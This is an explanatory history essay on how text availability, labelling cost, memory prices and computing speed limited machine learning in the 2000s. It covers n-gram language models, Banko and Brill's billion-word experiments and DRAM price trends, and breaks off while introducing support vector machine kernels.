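# Digital text, memory cost and online knowledge as limits on machine learning in the 2000s

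## What a learning program needed in 2000

In machine learning, a program learns to do a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. In the 2000s engineers used it to build spam filters, speech recognisers, translation systems and search engines. Each of these programs needed data, a machine with enough memory and speed to process it, and a method for learning from it. In 2000 data and capable machines were both scarce. Most programs that learned from language trained on about a million words, a gigabyte of working memory was a major expense, and little of what people had written was in a form that a computer could read. Yet neural networks, the family of methods behind the AI systems of the 2020s, already existed. People explaining why those networks did so little at the time have usually blamed one missing input.

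### Learning from examples

A learning program contains a model, which is a formula with adjustable numbers, and learning means setting those numbers. Some methods set them by counting. A spam filter, for example, can tally how often "lottery" occurs in junk mail and in other mail. A neural network, which consists of many simple connected units, sets them by trial and error. MacKenzie (2026), in *AI's Scale*, describes how the network repeatedly predicts the next word of a sentence, or whether a picture contains a cat, and then adjusts its numbers according to the right answer. With either method, researchers measure the result on a test set, which is material not used in training, because a program that had only stored its training examples would score perfectly on them.

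For the spam filter, somebody has to mark each message as junk or not. Examples with the right answer attached are labelled data, and those without it are unlabelled. Labelled data takes much more work to get. *Text Classification from Labeled and Unlabeled Documents using EM* (Nigam, McCallum and colleagues, 1999) used articles from Usenet, a system of online discussion groups, where anyone could collect thousands of articles for free. The paper cites an earlier program that picked out articles of interest to one reader. After that reader had labelled about 1,000 articles, the program was right only about half the time, even on the 10% of articles where its confidence was highest.

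Nigam and colleagues tried to reduce the number of labelled articles a program needed by also training it on unlabelled ones. The program trained on the labelled articles, guessed labels for the unlabelled ones, retrained on both, and repeated the last two steps until the guesses settled. This works because related words tend to appear together. If "homework" marks a category in the labelled articles, and "lecture" often appears with "homework" in the unlabelled ones, then "lecture" becomes a clue to that category too. To identify an article's discussion group with 70% accuracy, ordinary training needed 2,000 labelled articles, while the new method needed 600 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled ones. The unlabelled articles sometimes lowered accuracy when real text departed from the method's assumptions.

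A program that learns to predict the next word doesn't need people to label its data. The text supplies the right answer, so any page of prose can be used for training.

### Predicting the next word by counting

A language model is a program that gives a probability to each possible next word. It learns from a corpus, a collection of machine-readable text, by dividing the text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. The standard kind in 2000 was the n-gram model, which estimates probabilities by counting pairs, triples, or longer runs of words. *Two Decades of Statistical Language Modeling* (Rosenfeld, 2000) reports that virtually every commercial speech recogniser used some form of it.

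*N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a corpus of three sentences: "I am Sam", "Sam I am", and "I do not like green eggs and ham". The word "I" occurs three times, twice before "am" and once before "do". A model built on word pairs therefore gives "am" a probability of 2/3 after "I", and "do" a probability of 1/3. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its first word, each word that follows, and the sentence ending after its last word. Two of the three sentences begin with "I", "am" follows "I" two times out of three, "Sam" follows "am" one time out of two, and "Sam" ends its sentence one time out of two. So "I am Sam" has probability 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/9.

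The sentence "I do not like green ham" is grammatical and all its words are in the corpus, but "green" occurs there only before "eggs", so the model gives the sentence a probability of zero. Researchers deal with this by smoothing, which takes a little probability away from the sequences in the corpus and spreads it over those that are missing. This removes the zeros, but the probabilities it gives to the missing sequences are guesses, since there are no counts to base them on.

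More text is the better solution, but the amount needed rises steeply with the length of the sequence. By Jurafsky and Martin's count, Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 tokens, 29,066 of them distinct. That makes about 844 million possible pairs and some 7 × 10^17 possible sequences of four, nearly all of which Shakespeare never wrote. According to Rosenfeld, even after 38 million words of newspaper articles, a third of the word triples in new articles from the same source had not occurred before. Each new sequence needs an entry in the table of counts, so a larger corpus also requires more storage.

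To compare two language models, researchers mostly use perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. For a test text of N words to which the model gives probability P, the formula is

perplexity = (1/P)^(1/N)

and lower is better. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with a language of three words, "red", "green" and "blue". The test text is "red red red red blue". A model that gives each colour probability 1/3 scores exactly 3, as if it were choosing blindly among three options at every step. A model that gives "red" 0.8 and the others 0.1 each scores 1.89. On real newspaper text, after training on 38 million words, a model that used only the frequency of single words scored 962, a model of pairs 170, and a model of triples 109.

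Perplexity is a convenient measure, but users of a speech recogniser care about wrong words. A lower perplexity usually, though not always, means fewer of them. Rosenfeld's rule of thumb was that a 5% reduction in perplexity made no practical difference, while a 30% reduction over a good baseline was significant and rare. The kind of text also matters. For casual telephone conversations, 2 million words of transcribed calls made a better corpus than 140 million words of television and radio news.

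### Memory, disk and processor

A learning program needed at least three separate resources from a computer. The processor does the arithmetic. DRAM, the working memory, holds the data that the processor needs quickly. The disk holds far more data per dollar than DRAM, but takes far longer to find any particular item.

These parts improved at different rates. *Latency Lags Bandwith* (Patterson, 2004) compared successive generations of hardware over 20 to 25 years. Processors and networks came to handle 1,000 to 2,000 times as much per second, but the delay before a single operation finished fell only by a factor of 20 to 40. Memory and disks improved most in capacity. By 2004 a processor could execute nearly a thousand instructions in the time it took to fetch one item from memory.

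Suppose a program has to update a table of word counts 100 million times, each time at an unpredictable place. The fastest disks in Patterson's comparison turned 15,000 times a minute, so the right spot took an average of two milliseconds to come round. By a rough estimate, the updates would take more than two days, not counting the time needed to move the disk's arm. If the table fit in DRAM and each fetch took a microsecond, a generous allowance, the updates would take less than two minutes. A faster processor would barely change either figure. A programmer could avoid most of the waiting by sorting the data first, so that the disk read everything in order, but that meant designing the whole program around the disk.

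Neural networks were often limited by computing speed rather than memory. Training one consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and the work is measured in FLOPs, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. A network might fit easily in memory and still take weeks to train. So the resource a researcher lacked most depended partly on the method they chose.

### The binding constraint

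The binding constraint is the input whose increase, with the others held fixed, would have improved results most. For example, a hypothetical research group might have 100 million words of text, enough DRAM for the counts from 10 million words, and a processor that can get through 40 million words before the project ends. Its model can learn from only 10 million words, so memory is the binding constraint.

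| Change | Words collected (millions) | Words that fit in memory (millions) | Words processed in time (millions) | Words the model learns from (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Ten times the text | 1,000 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Twice the memory | 100 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Twenty times the memory | 100 | 200 | 40 | 40 |

Buying ten times the text achieves nothing, because memory is the limit. Doubling the memory doubles the usable text, but twenty times the memory only quadruples it, because by then the processor is the limit. Data matters to any group with a larger machine, so the result for the group that bought text doesn't show that data is unimportant in general.

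In practice, researchers can often substitute one input for another. Nigam and colleagues used unlabelled articles in place of labelled ones. Builders of n-gram models discard rare sequences to save memory, which loses some accuracy. More of an input can also stop helping a given method. Rosenfeld reported an informal estimate from IBM that models of word pairs stop improving after several hundred million words, and models of triples after a few billion. A learning curve, which plots accuracy against the amount of training data, goes flat at that point. Beyond it, neither text nor memory is the limit, and only a different method would improve accuracy.

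### Five ways to be without an input

An input could be missing in quite different ways, and each kind of shortage would have required a different fix.

The data a learning program needs may not exist. Labels are the clearest example, because a person has to make each one. MacKenzie recounts that ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled pictures that became central to image recognition after 2010, exists only because its builders recruited some 49,000 people through an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

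In 2000, the material a learning program needed might exist only on paper or film. Hilbert (2017), in *Information Quantity*, estimates that less than 1% of the world's stored information was digital in 1986 and that the digital share passed half only in 2002. Hilbert and López (2011), in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, put it at 94% by 2007. These estimates cover sound, pictures and video as well as text, and treat every storage device as full, so they are a poor guide to how many books a program could have read. Photographed pages also had to be converted into machine-readable characters by optical character recognition (OCR) software before a program could use them as text.

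Licensing or ownership may restrict access to digital text. In *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Web as Corpus*, Kilgarriff and Grefenstette (2003) name copyright as a continuing limit on conventional corpora. They also describe a related technical problem, the "hidden Web" of databases that readers could search through a form but search engines did not index. One of these, the medical database MEDLINE, held more than five billion words.

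Other material was open to everyone but too expensive to store or process. Kilgarriff and Grefenstette estimated that the search engine AltaVista indexed about 76 billion words of English in March 2001, over 700 times the size of the 100-million-word British National Corpus, a standard collection of the day. By 2003, the pages Google searched contained more than 20 terabytes of text. A linguist with an ordinary computer could save a small selection of pages, or search for a phrase and note the number of hits, but could not store all the text.

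The last possibility is that the input is there and researchers could use it, but hardly anyone believes it will help. This is the hardest case to recognise afterwards. When large corpora first appeared at the main computational linguistics conference in 1989, many attendees doubted that they belonged in the subject. In his survey, Rosenfeld expected online text to keep growing exponentially, but he expected the language models of the time to gain little from it. His doubt was more careful because it concerned only existing models, but a reader deciding in 2000 whether to spend a year gathering text could reasonably have taken it as advice not to. Hardware can go unused in a similar way. According to MacKenzie, neural network specialists began to realise only around 2010 that chips made for video games could do their multiplications quickly.

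### Data, hardware or ideas

Explanations of the slow start mostly come down to one of three claims about which input arrived last.

One answer is that it needed data. Alexander Wissner-Gross argued this in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* (2016), using the dates of well-known advances. In 2015, Google DeepMind's software matched human players at 29 Atari games, using a variant of a learning method published 23 years earlier and a collection of games that had been available for two years. On average, the advances he examined came about 18 years after the method and less than three years after the dataset. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* argues that all four big breakthroughs in large language models happened because developers unlocked a new source of data. But the dates alone don't show that data was the limit, because people tend to assemble a dataset when they think a task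 is coming within reach, and they may think so because machines have become fast enough.

A rival claim is that hardware was the last of these needs to be met. In a 2019 interview that MacKenzie quotes, Geoffrey Hinton, a leading advocate of neural networks, recalled that he and his colleagues used to blame their algorithms for poor results. "It turned out it was mainly a question of scale", he said. Scale here means the size of the network. A larger network needs more computation, but it usually needs more data as well, so the remark is not purely about hardware.

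The remaining claim is that researchers lacked ideas. Rosenfeld made a version of it in 2000, when he argued that several fields already had as much text as their models could use, and that progress now depended on finding ways to build knowledge of language into those models.

Hinton's answer combines all three. In his lecture slides *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets* (2015), he asked what had been wrong in 1986 with backpropagation, the standard way of training a neural network, which passes the error in its output back through its layers. He listed four faults: labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, computers were millions of times too slow, the starting values were badly chosen, and each unit used the wrong mathematical function. He exempted time-delay and convolutional networks, in which backpropagation made good use of several layers early on. As a general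 way to train networks with many layers, though, backpropagation was by this account a premature idea, meaning that it worked later but nobody could make it work, or show that it worked, with the means of its time. Hinton did not say in the list how much each fault mattered, and the two that concern method are unrelated to the linguistic knowledge that Rosenfeld wanted.

The three claims lead to different predictions. If hardware was the last to arrive, a 1980s method should work well on 1980s data when run on a modern machine. If data came last, the method should not work well in that test, but should work well on newer data with only 1980s computing power. If ideas came last, a modern method should work well on 1980s data, even when run on a 1980s machine.

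## Small corpora and the first tests with a billion words, 1990 to 2003

A researcher can test whether a method lacks data by training it, unchanged, on far more text. Speech researchers had partly done this with their language models, but hardly anyone tried it for most other language tasks in the 1990s. In *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, Banko and Brill (2001) cite estimates of over 500 billion readily accessible words on the web. Yet they report that the average training corpus in papers at the Workshop on Very Large Corpora was about the same size in 2000 as in 1995. Researchers trained on shared collections, and those with grammatical labels were small.

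### The shared corpora

The oldest corpus in wide use was the Brown Corpus, which W. Nelson Francis and Henry Kučera compiled in 1963 and 1964 with money from the US Office of Education and Brown University. According to VARIENG's *The Standard Corpus of Present-Day Edited American English (the Brown Corpus)*, it has 500 samples of 2,000 words or slightly more, all from texts of 1961, for a total of about a million words. Francis and Kučera's *Manual of Information* (1964, revised 1979) gives 1979 as the completion date of a version with a grammatical tag on each word, such as "noun" or "verb", fifteen years after the plain text.

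Programs that analyse whole sentences need examples of correct analyses. Between 1989 and 1992, a team at the University of Pennsylvania produced such examples in the Penn Treebank. Its words are tagged, and much of the text is also parsed into trees that show how words combine into phrases and phrases into sentences. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus 1993) reports 4.9 million tagged words, 2.9 million of them also parsed. About 1.1 million of the parsed words came from Dow Jones news stories, and nearly 1.2 million from the Brown Corpus. US military research agencies supported the work, and the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes language data, offered the treebank to its members on CD-ROM.

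The small size of the corpus affected its labels. The tagged Brown Corpus distinguishes 87 basic kinds of word, and some later projects used well over 100. The Treebank team cut the list to 36, partly because a program that learns from counts would have found too few examples of the finer kinds. The team also stopped requiring annotators to separate the phrases a verb needs ("put the book on the table") from optional ones ("read the book on Tuesday"). Annotators could not make the distinction consistently, and skipping the unclear cases let them label another 150 to 200 words an hour.

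Translation programs needed the same text in two languages. IBM researchers used Hansard, the record of Canadian parliamentary debates in English and French, for early work on statistical translation. Text in a single language was far more plentiful, especially news.

| Corpus | Contents | Words (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brown Corpus | American texts from 1961 | 1 |
| Switchboard | Transcribed telephone conversations | 2.5 |
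| Penn Treebank | News stories, the Brown texts and other material, with grammatical labels | 4.9 |
| Wall Street Journal collection | Newspaper articles | 40 |
| British National Corpus | British writing and speech | 100 |
| Broadcast News | Transcribed television and radio news | 140 |
| Reuters Corpus Volume 1 | Newswire | 193 |
| North American News Text Corpus and supplement | Newspapers and newswire | 952 |

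### Rare words

A million words of text contain many examples of common words but very few of most others. In *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, Curran and Osborne (2002) counted how often each word appeared in 1.145 billion words of news. "The" made up 4.95% of the words, so a million words of such text would contain it almost 50,000 times. "Tightness", which few readers would find unusual, would occur about twice.

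Zipf's law describes this pattern. If the commonest word in a corpus occurs K times, the word at rank r occurs roughly

count(r) = K / r

times. The law also predicts how many words are rare. A word occurs at least n times if its rank is no lower than K/n, so the number of different words that occur exactly n times is about

K/n − K/(n + 1) = K / (n(n + 1)).

The whole vocabulary is then K words, of which half occur once, a sixth twice and a twelfth three times.

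Real vocabularies are much smaller than K, because frequencies fall faster than the law predicts among rare words, but the proportions it predicts are fairly accurate. *Corpus size for lexicography*, a message to the Corpora mailing list, gives figures from the Cobuild dictionary project at Birmingham University. In 1993, 213,684 of the 475,633 word forms (45%) in a 121-million-word corpus occurred only once. By 2000 the corpus had 418 million words and 938,914 word forms, and 47% of them occurred once. The extra text improved the counts for words already in the corpus but also added several hundred thousand new word forms, most of them rare. The lexicographer who wrote the message wanted at least ten examples of a word before writing a dictionary entry.

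Specific word sequences are even rarer than individual words. Rosenfeld notes that even among the word triples that did occur in 38 million words of newspaper text, the vast majority occurred only once. So the quality of an n-gram model depended heavily on smoothing.

Goodman's *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* (2001) explains why a speech recogniser can't rely on plain counts of word sequences. If a corpus contains "party on" 20 times, but never followed by "Tuesday", then "Tuesday" gets a probability of zero there, and the recogniser can't recognise it however clearly somebody says it. If "party on Stan Chen's birthday" occurs once, "Stan" gets a probability of 1/20 after "party on", which is far too high.

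One standard correction, the Good-Turing formula, treats a sequence that occurred r times as if it had occurred

(r + 1) × n(r + 1) / n(r)

times, where n(r) is the number of different sequences that occurred exactly r times. With the proportions from Zipf's law, an item that occurred once counts as 2 × (1/6) / (1/2), or two thirds of an occurrence, and one that occurred twice counts as 1.5. The method gives the probability it saves in this way to sequences that never occurred.

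A language model that reserves some probability for word sequences missing from its training text still has to divide that probability among them. The simplest way is to favour common words, but this gives too much to a word like "Francisco", which is common only because "San Francisco" is. Kneser-Ney smoothing instead favours words that follow many different words, so "on Tuesday" gets more than "on Francisco". Another approach groups similar words, so that "party on Monday" and "party on Wednesday" become evidence for "party on Tuesday". The neural language model that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published in 2003 learned such similarities by itself.

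### Contests on a million words

Work of this kind gets more out of a fixed amount of text, and researchers judged it by comparing methods on the same corpus. By 2001, at least half a dozen families of methods were competing on a typical problem, choosing between easily confused words such as "weather" and "whether". Every published comparison had used less than a million words of training text. Banko and Brill complained that many papers in the field showed one system only slightly ahead of others on a popular task, and they saw no reason to expect the rankings to hold with more text.

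There were already signs that methods might rank differently on larger corpora. In *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling* (1996), Chen and Goodman examined how training corpus size affected the relative performance of smoothing methods. In later results that Goodman reproduces, two of the older methods swap ranks as the corpus grows. Goodman therefore ran most of his experiments at four corpus sizes, from 100,000 to 284 million words.

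Two later studies used topic models to trace the field's interests. A topic model is a program that finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same documents and estimates how much of each document belongs to each group. *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models* (Hall, Jurafsky and Manning, 2008) applied one to some 12,500 papers in computational linguistics. The share of work on probabilistic models began to rise around 1988, followed by classification and tagging. Work on meaning declined steeply from 1978 to 2001. The papers most typical of the probabilistic topic include Chen and Goodman's comparison of smoothing methods, another smoothing study from 1989, and a 2002 paper on shrinking language models.

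*Towards a Computational History of the ACL* (Anderson, McFarland and Jurafsky, 2012) follows authors as they move between topics. Its lists of each topic's typical words show how closely research had become tied to particular datasets. The list for statistical parsing includes "treebank", "Penn" and "WSJ" (Wall Street Journal), and the list for experimental method includes "accuracy", "baseline" and "better".

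These studies show what people wrote about, but the reasons are harder to establish. Anderson and colleagues emphasise government funding. From 1989 to 1994, the US defence research agency DARPA and other government bodies sponsored evaluations in which research groups ran their systems on a common task, such as answering questions about flights or extracting facts about events from news reports. These evaluations drew speech researchers, who already used statistical methods, into computational linguistics. Of the 50 most prolific authors who first appeared in 1989, 25 worked on speech recognition, and 9 of those stayed after the evaluations ended. Hall and colleagues also found a link with speech in six of the ten most typical papers of 1988, the year before the evaluations began.

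The turn to statistics was partly due to new people and funding, as well as new corpora, and these influences are difficult to separate. DARPA also helped pay for the Penn Treebank, which includes text from the evaluations on news reports and flights.

### The expected limit for language models

Language models needed no labels, so researchers could train them on much larger corpora. In 2000, the prevailing view was that these models had little more to gain from additional text. According to Rosenfeld, they had improved dramatically wherever large amounts of text became available, but the gains had begun to level off. The IBM estimate was that models of word pairs would stop improving well before models of word triples.

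That order is plausible because a model of pairs uses only the previous word to predict the next one. Once it has good estimates for the pairs that people actually use, more text changes those estimates only slightly. A model of triples has many more numbers to estimate. Goodman's vocabulary of 58,546 words allows 3.4 billion pairs and about 200 trillion triples, though most would never occur in English.

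Rosenfeld had other reasons to doubt that more text was the answer. Adding broadcast news to transcribed calls did little to improve models of telephone conversation. By one estimate, another million words of conversation would have helped more than 30 million words from other sources. Perplexity doubled even when a model trained on Dow Jones stories was tested on Associated Press stories from the same period.

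In experiments at IBM and elsewhere, people easily beat language models at predicting or correcting text, apparently by drawing on grammar, common sense and knowledge of the subject. Attempts to build such knowledge into models, as Rosenfeld wanted, had mostly brought modest gains. Looking further back in the text did not help much either. One model that considered the previous 20 words took many months to train and reduced perplexity by 4%.

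Goodman combined most of the promising techniques of the previous decade and compared the result with a standard trigram model. The combination reduced perplexity by up to 50% with 100,000 words of training text and by 41% with 284 million. Most of the advantage therefore remained after an almost 3,000-fold increase in data.

In practice, the system made only 8.9% fewer word errors in speech recognition, and Goodman considered it far too large and slow for a product. He thought models of triples remained standard because no improvement justified the extra memory and time it needed. Another group had cut errors by 12% with a model four times as large that needed 32 times as much processor time. Goodman suspected that adding training text would have achieved about as much. Neither he nor Rosenfeld had results from the billions of words at which IBM expected models of triples to stop improving.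 A real test came only later in the decade, when search companies built trillion-word models.

### One billion words

Michele Banko and Eric Brill worked at Microsoft Research. Brill knew the contests firsthand, since his doctoral work had grown out of the Penn Treebank project. The two wanted a better grammar checker, and they could have modified the learning methods, invented new ones or designed more elaborate clues for them to use. All of these were expensive, so they decided to first try training existing methods on much more text.

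For Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, the task was to choose between words that people often confuse. They used ten pairs:

- accept, except
- affect, effect
- among, between
- its, it's
- peace, piece
- principal, principle
- then, than
- their, there
- weather, whether
- your, you're

A marker replaces each occurrence of either word of a pair in the test text, and the program has to decide which word was there. Nobody has to label the training data, because well-edited text nearly always contains the right word.

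The training corpus contained a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts, literature and other prose, about 1,000 times as much as anyone had used for this problem. The test text was a million words from the Wall Street Journal, which the training corpus excluded. Banko and Brill trained each method on a million words, then five million, and so on up to the full billion. They drew sentences at random from all the sources in proportion to their size, so the mixture stayed the same as the corpus grew.

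They compared four methods. Naive Bayes counts how often each clue occurs with each word and multiplies the resulting probabilities. The perceptron and winnow give every clue a weight and change the weights after a mistake, the perceptron by adding or subtracting and winnow by multiplying or dividing. These three used the standard clues for the task, which were nearby words and short patterns of words and parts of speech. The fourth method, a "memory-based" learner, used only the word on each side. To fill the gap in "know ___ it", it checks which of the two candidates occurred more often between "know" and "it" in the training text. If neither occurred there, it tries "know" alone, then "it" alone, and if those fail too, it picks the more common candidate.

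All four kept improving up to a billion words. Their accuracy, averaged over the ten pairs, approximately followed

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(words),

with different values of a and b for each method. Each tenfold increase in text therefore added about the same number of percentage points. This can't continue forever, because accuracy stops at 100%, but there was no sign of a limit at the million words that the field normally used.

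The formula also explains why researchers could have thought otherwise. Going from 100,000 to 200,000 words adds 0.30 × b to the accuracy, while going from 900,000 to a million adds only 0.046 × b, so anyone who adds text in equal steps will see the curve flatten. Banko and Brill drew such a curve for winnow using the million-word Brown Corpus, and more text appeared likely to bring only minor gains. Earlier learning curves for parsers had also seemed to level off at around a million words.

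The differences between methods were small by comparison. In the companion experiments, which tested five methods, the worst method trained on about 20 million words beat the best trained on one million. The rankings also changed with more text, and the memory-based learner went from among the best at a million words to the worst at a billion. Researchers who chose the method that did best on the usual corpus would have had the wrong one if they later got more text.

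Voting, a popular way of combining methods, also stopped helping as corpora grew. Banko and Brill added up the scores that three of the methods gave to each candidate. With very small corpora, the combination beat each method alone, but beyond a million words it gained little, and with the largest corpora it did worse than the best method alone. With more training data, the methods made more of the same mistakes. In one comparison of two methods, when one was wrong, the other was right 26% of the time after training on a million words, but only 16% after a billion.

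Model size also grew steadily with the corpus. Banko and Brill warned that where storage was scarce, a product might not be able to use a model trained on a billion words without compressing it. One method in the companion experiments could not run on more than 100 million words.

For this task, the amount of data had been the main limit on performance at a million words. But the task was favourable because neighbouring words usually determine the answer and no one had to label the examples by hand. Curran and Osborne cite one replication on a harder problem, automatic thesaurus construction, where a very large corpus also improved results significantly.

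### Errors that more text would not fix

Banko and Brill also examined by hand a sample of the errors winnow still made after training on a billion words. They attributed 57% to sparse context, meaning that the sentence contained a helpful word which had never appeared in the training text with the right answer. An example is "It's baseball's only team-owned spring training site". More text might correct these errors. Another 42% came from sentences such as "It's like you're king of the hill", where the nearby words don't determine the answer and the program would need to analyze more of the sentence. The remaining 1% were mistakes in the newspaper. By this rough count, more data was still the greater need at a billion words, but better methods had become nearly as important.

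Curran and Osborne tested whether a billion words are enough even to establish how common a word is. They joined three news collections and kept the articles in their original order, because shuffling would have broken up the natural clusters of words. After every 5 million words, they recalculated each word's frequency and compared it with its frequency in the whole collection.

Frequency estimates for "the" and similar words were within about 10% of their final values after the first 5 million words. For moderately common words such as "speculation", early estimates were often far too low, some by almost half, and many took around 800 million words to come within 10%. The estimate for "tightness" never settled, although the word occurred 2,652 times. If those occurrences had been independent, the estimate should have been accurate to about 2%.

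Words occur in bursts rather than independently, because a news event or an editor's preference brings a word into many articles at once and the word then disappears. "Cricket" had two such bursts in the collection. A model that gives each word one fixed probability can't represent these bursts, however much text it learns from. Curran and Osborne concluded that using large corpora required more work on statistical models, rather than less.

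Curran and Osborne's result limits what a corpus can do for a simple model, but it doesn't contradict the learning curves. A program choosing between "weather" and "whether" relies mainly on the words around the gap, so it can improve even if the overall frequency of either word is still drifting. Some of the drift came from how they built the collection, since each switch to a new source could bring a different house style.

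### The price of labels

Banko and Brill proposed that the field spend more effort on enlarging its labelled corpora and less on comparing methods. For most tasks this would be expensive, because ordinary text doesn't contain the labels. A newspaper article shows whether the writer chose "then" or "than", but it doesn't mark which phrase modifies which.

In the companion paper they estimated what it would cost to tag a billion words. A program would tag the text first, with 95% accuracy, and people would check it for $10 an hour. If they needed 5 seconds to confirm a correct tag and 15 seconds to fix a wrong one, the average would be

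0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 15 = 5.5 seconds per word.

That comes to about 1.5 million hours of work and $15 million, which Banko and Brill considered clearly infeasible. If software could identify exactly which tags were wrong, people would have to correct only 5% of the words, and the cost would fall to $2 million. If each correction also fixed nine similar errors, the cost would fall to $200,000.

The first figure is probably too high because it implies a speed of about 650 words an hour, whereas Marcus's annotators corrected more than 3,000 an hour after a month of practice. At that rate the tags would cost about $3.3 million. The two lower figures are more doubtful because they assume that software can find every error with no false alarms.

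Parses were harder to produce. After three or four months of experience, the Treebank annotators corrected the parses of roughly 750 words an hour, so at the same wage a billion words would cost about $13 million. Marcus calculated that a team of five people, each working three hours a day, could parse 2.5 million words a year. At that rate, a billion words would take 400 years.

In machine translation, the label for a sentence is its translation, which a human translator has to write. Researchers could use Hansard, the record of Canadian parliamentary debates, for free because the government had already paid its translators. Hansard didn't help with other language pairs and was of limited use for text unlike parliamentary debate. As late as 2008, an abstract by Snover, Dorr and Schwartz on the aggregator Sciweavers described such bilingual data as expensive to generate.

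### Learning with fewer labels

Collecting a billion labels was impractical for most tasks, so researchers looked for ways to benefit from a large corpus while labelling little of it. In active learning, the program selects the examples that people should label. In semi-supervised learning, it trains on unlabelled examples as well as labelled ones, as Nigam and colleagues' newsgroup program did. Earlier studies had mostly tested both methods on small amounts of data, so Banko and Brill tried them on their billion words.

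For active learning, Banko and Brill made ten versions of the naive Bayes program, each trained on a different random sample from the same million labelled words. All ten then voted on new examples. A human label would be most informative where the versions disagreed. Choosing only the most disputed cases gave a training set with too many difficult examples, so they took half the examples from those cases and half at random. For the same number of labels, this gave higher accuracy than taking examples as they came. The method also worked better when the program could choose from 100 million words than from 5 million, so unlabelled text was useful even when people could label only a small part of it. The experiment was a simulation, because the correct labels were already in the text. Real annotators might have found the disputed cases slower to label.

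The semi-supervised experiment used no additional human labels. When all ten versions agreed on an answer, they were right 87% of the time, compared with 69% when nine agreed. Banko and Brill therefore accepted every unanimous answer as a label, added those examples to the original million words and trained again. The last row of the table below shows the accuracy with a billion correctly labelled words.

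| Training text | "then" or "than" | "among" or "between" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million labelled words | 96.24% | 81.83% |
| Plus unanimous answers from 5 million words | 95.88% | 83.13% |
| Plus unanimous answers from 10 million words | 96.20% | 83.35% |
| Plus unanimous answers from 100 million words | 97.15% | 82.70% |
| Plus unanimous answers from 500 million words | 95.88% | 82.48% |
| 1 billion labelled words | 98.78% | 90.21% |

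For "then" and "than", the program's own labels gave at best about a third of the improvement that a billion correct labels gave. For "among" and "between", they gave less than a fifth. In both cases accuracy then fell as more text was added. Parsing had produced a similar result in 1996, when Eugene Charniak trained a parser on a million words of correct parses, ran it on another 30 million words and used its output as further training data. The parser improved only slightly.

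Banko and Brill thought the decline probably came from biased selection. The examples on which all ten versions agree are not a fair sample of the language, and at some point this bias does more harm than the extra examples do good. Results were worse when they accepted every label from 500 million words, with accuracy falling to 76% for "then" and "than" and to 53% for "among" and "between". They suggested combining the two approaches, so that people would label some of the cases where the program's answer was uncertain.

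## The price of memory and the methods it favoured, 2000 to 2008

By 2001 a researcher could collect a billion words of unlabelled text, but a program also needed memory to store what it learned from them. Most methods of the time ran fast only if the whole model fit in DRAM, so the price of DRAM helped determine which methods researchers used. Several well-known methods of the decade reduced the amount of DRAM a model needed.

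### The price of a gigabyte

In 2000 DRAM cost about $1 per megabyte, or $1,000 per gigabyte, according to the University of Hamburg course slides *BM V07 Storage Trends* (2002). A typical DRAM size was 64 megabytes. Disk space cost a twentieth as much, about $50 per gigabyte.

Five years later the price of memory was down by more than nine tenths. *When was the last time RAM was this expensive?* (2026) cites an e-mail receipt for a May 2005 order of 512 megabytes at $38, or $76 per gigabyte. By April 2010 the price per gigabyte was about $30, according to DigiPen's *Cost Comparisons*. Tom's Hardware's *DRAM Pricing Collapses* reports that the contract price of a two-gigabyte module, which large buyers pay, fell from over $44 in June 2010 to about $21 some months later, or roughly $10.50 per gigabyte.

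Prices fell unevenly. DigiPen's figures are $70 for November 2007, hardly less than the price on the 2005 receipt, and $20 for April 2008. The advertisements from Australian computer magazines collected in *historical storage prices raw data* (stevej, 2007) also show a steep fall from 2002 to 2005 and a much smaller one from 2005 to 2007. A laboratory that put off buying memory for two years after 2005 therefore gained little, but by waiting another five months it could have bought three times as much for the same money.

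John C. McCallum, a retired computer science professor, compiled the longest public record of DRAM prices, which begins in 1957. AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* fitted an inflation-adjusted trend to it and found that prices fell by about 36% a year, or tenfold every five years. From 2010 they fell by only 15% a year, a rate at which a tenfold drop takes 14 years. McCallum's record shows the lowest listed retail price at each date, which, according to the notes to Stanford's *Memory Prices*, is neither an average nor a confirmed sale. A university buying memory for a server would usually have paid more.

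### The four-gigabyte ceiling

Money was not the only limit. A processor finds each byte in memory by its number, called an address, and most computers in 2000 used addresses of 32 binary digits. That allows

2³² = 4,294,967,296

different addresses, so one program could use at most about four gigabytes at a time. The operating system reserved part of this range for itself, which often left a program with two or three.

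In 2000 few people reached the address limit, because four gigabytes of memory cost about $4,000. The same amount cost about $300 by 2005 and about $80 by April 2008. At some point in between, the address limit replaced price as the main obstacle for many users. Large servers had used 64-bit addresses since the 1990s, and 64-bit processors for ordinary PCs went on sale in 2003, but to benefit from them, owners also needed a new operating system and new versions of their programs.

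### Two tables that did not fit

Support vector machines were among the most popular learning methods of the decade. A support vector machine sorts examples into two classes by comparing each new example with those in the training set. The comparison uses a kernel, a function K that gives a number for how similar two examples are. If yᵢ is +1 or −1 according to the class of training example xᵢ, the score for a new example x is

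f(x) = Σ aᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b,

and its sign gives the predicted class. Training sets the coefficients aᵢ, which say how much each training example counts. It does so by maximising

Σ aᵢ − ½ Σ Σ aᵢ aⱼ yᵢ yⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where every aᵢ lies between zero and a fixed maximum and the sum of all aᵢyᵢ is zero. The double sum runs over every pair of training examples, so the obvious procedure is to calculate all the similarities once and keep them in a table.

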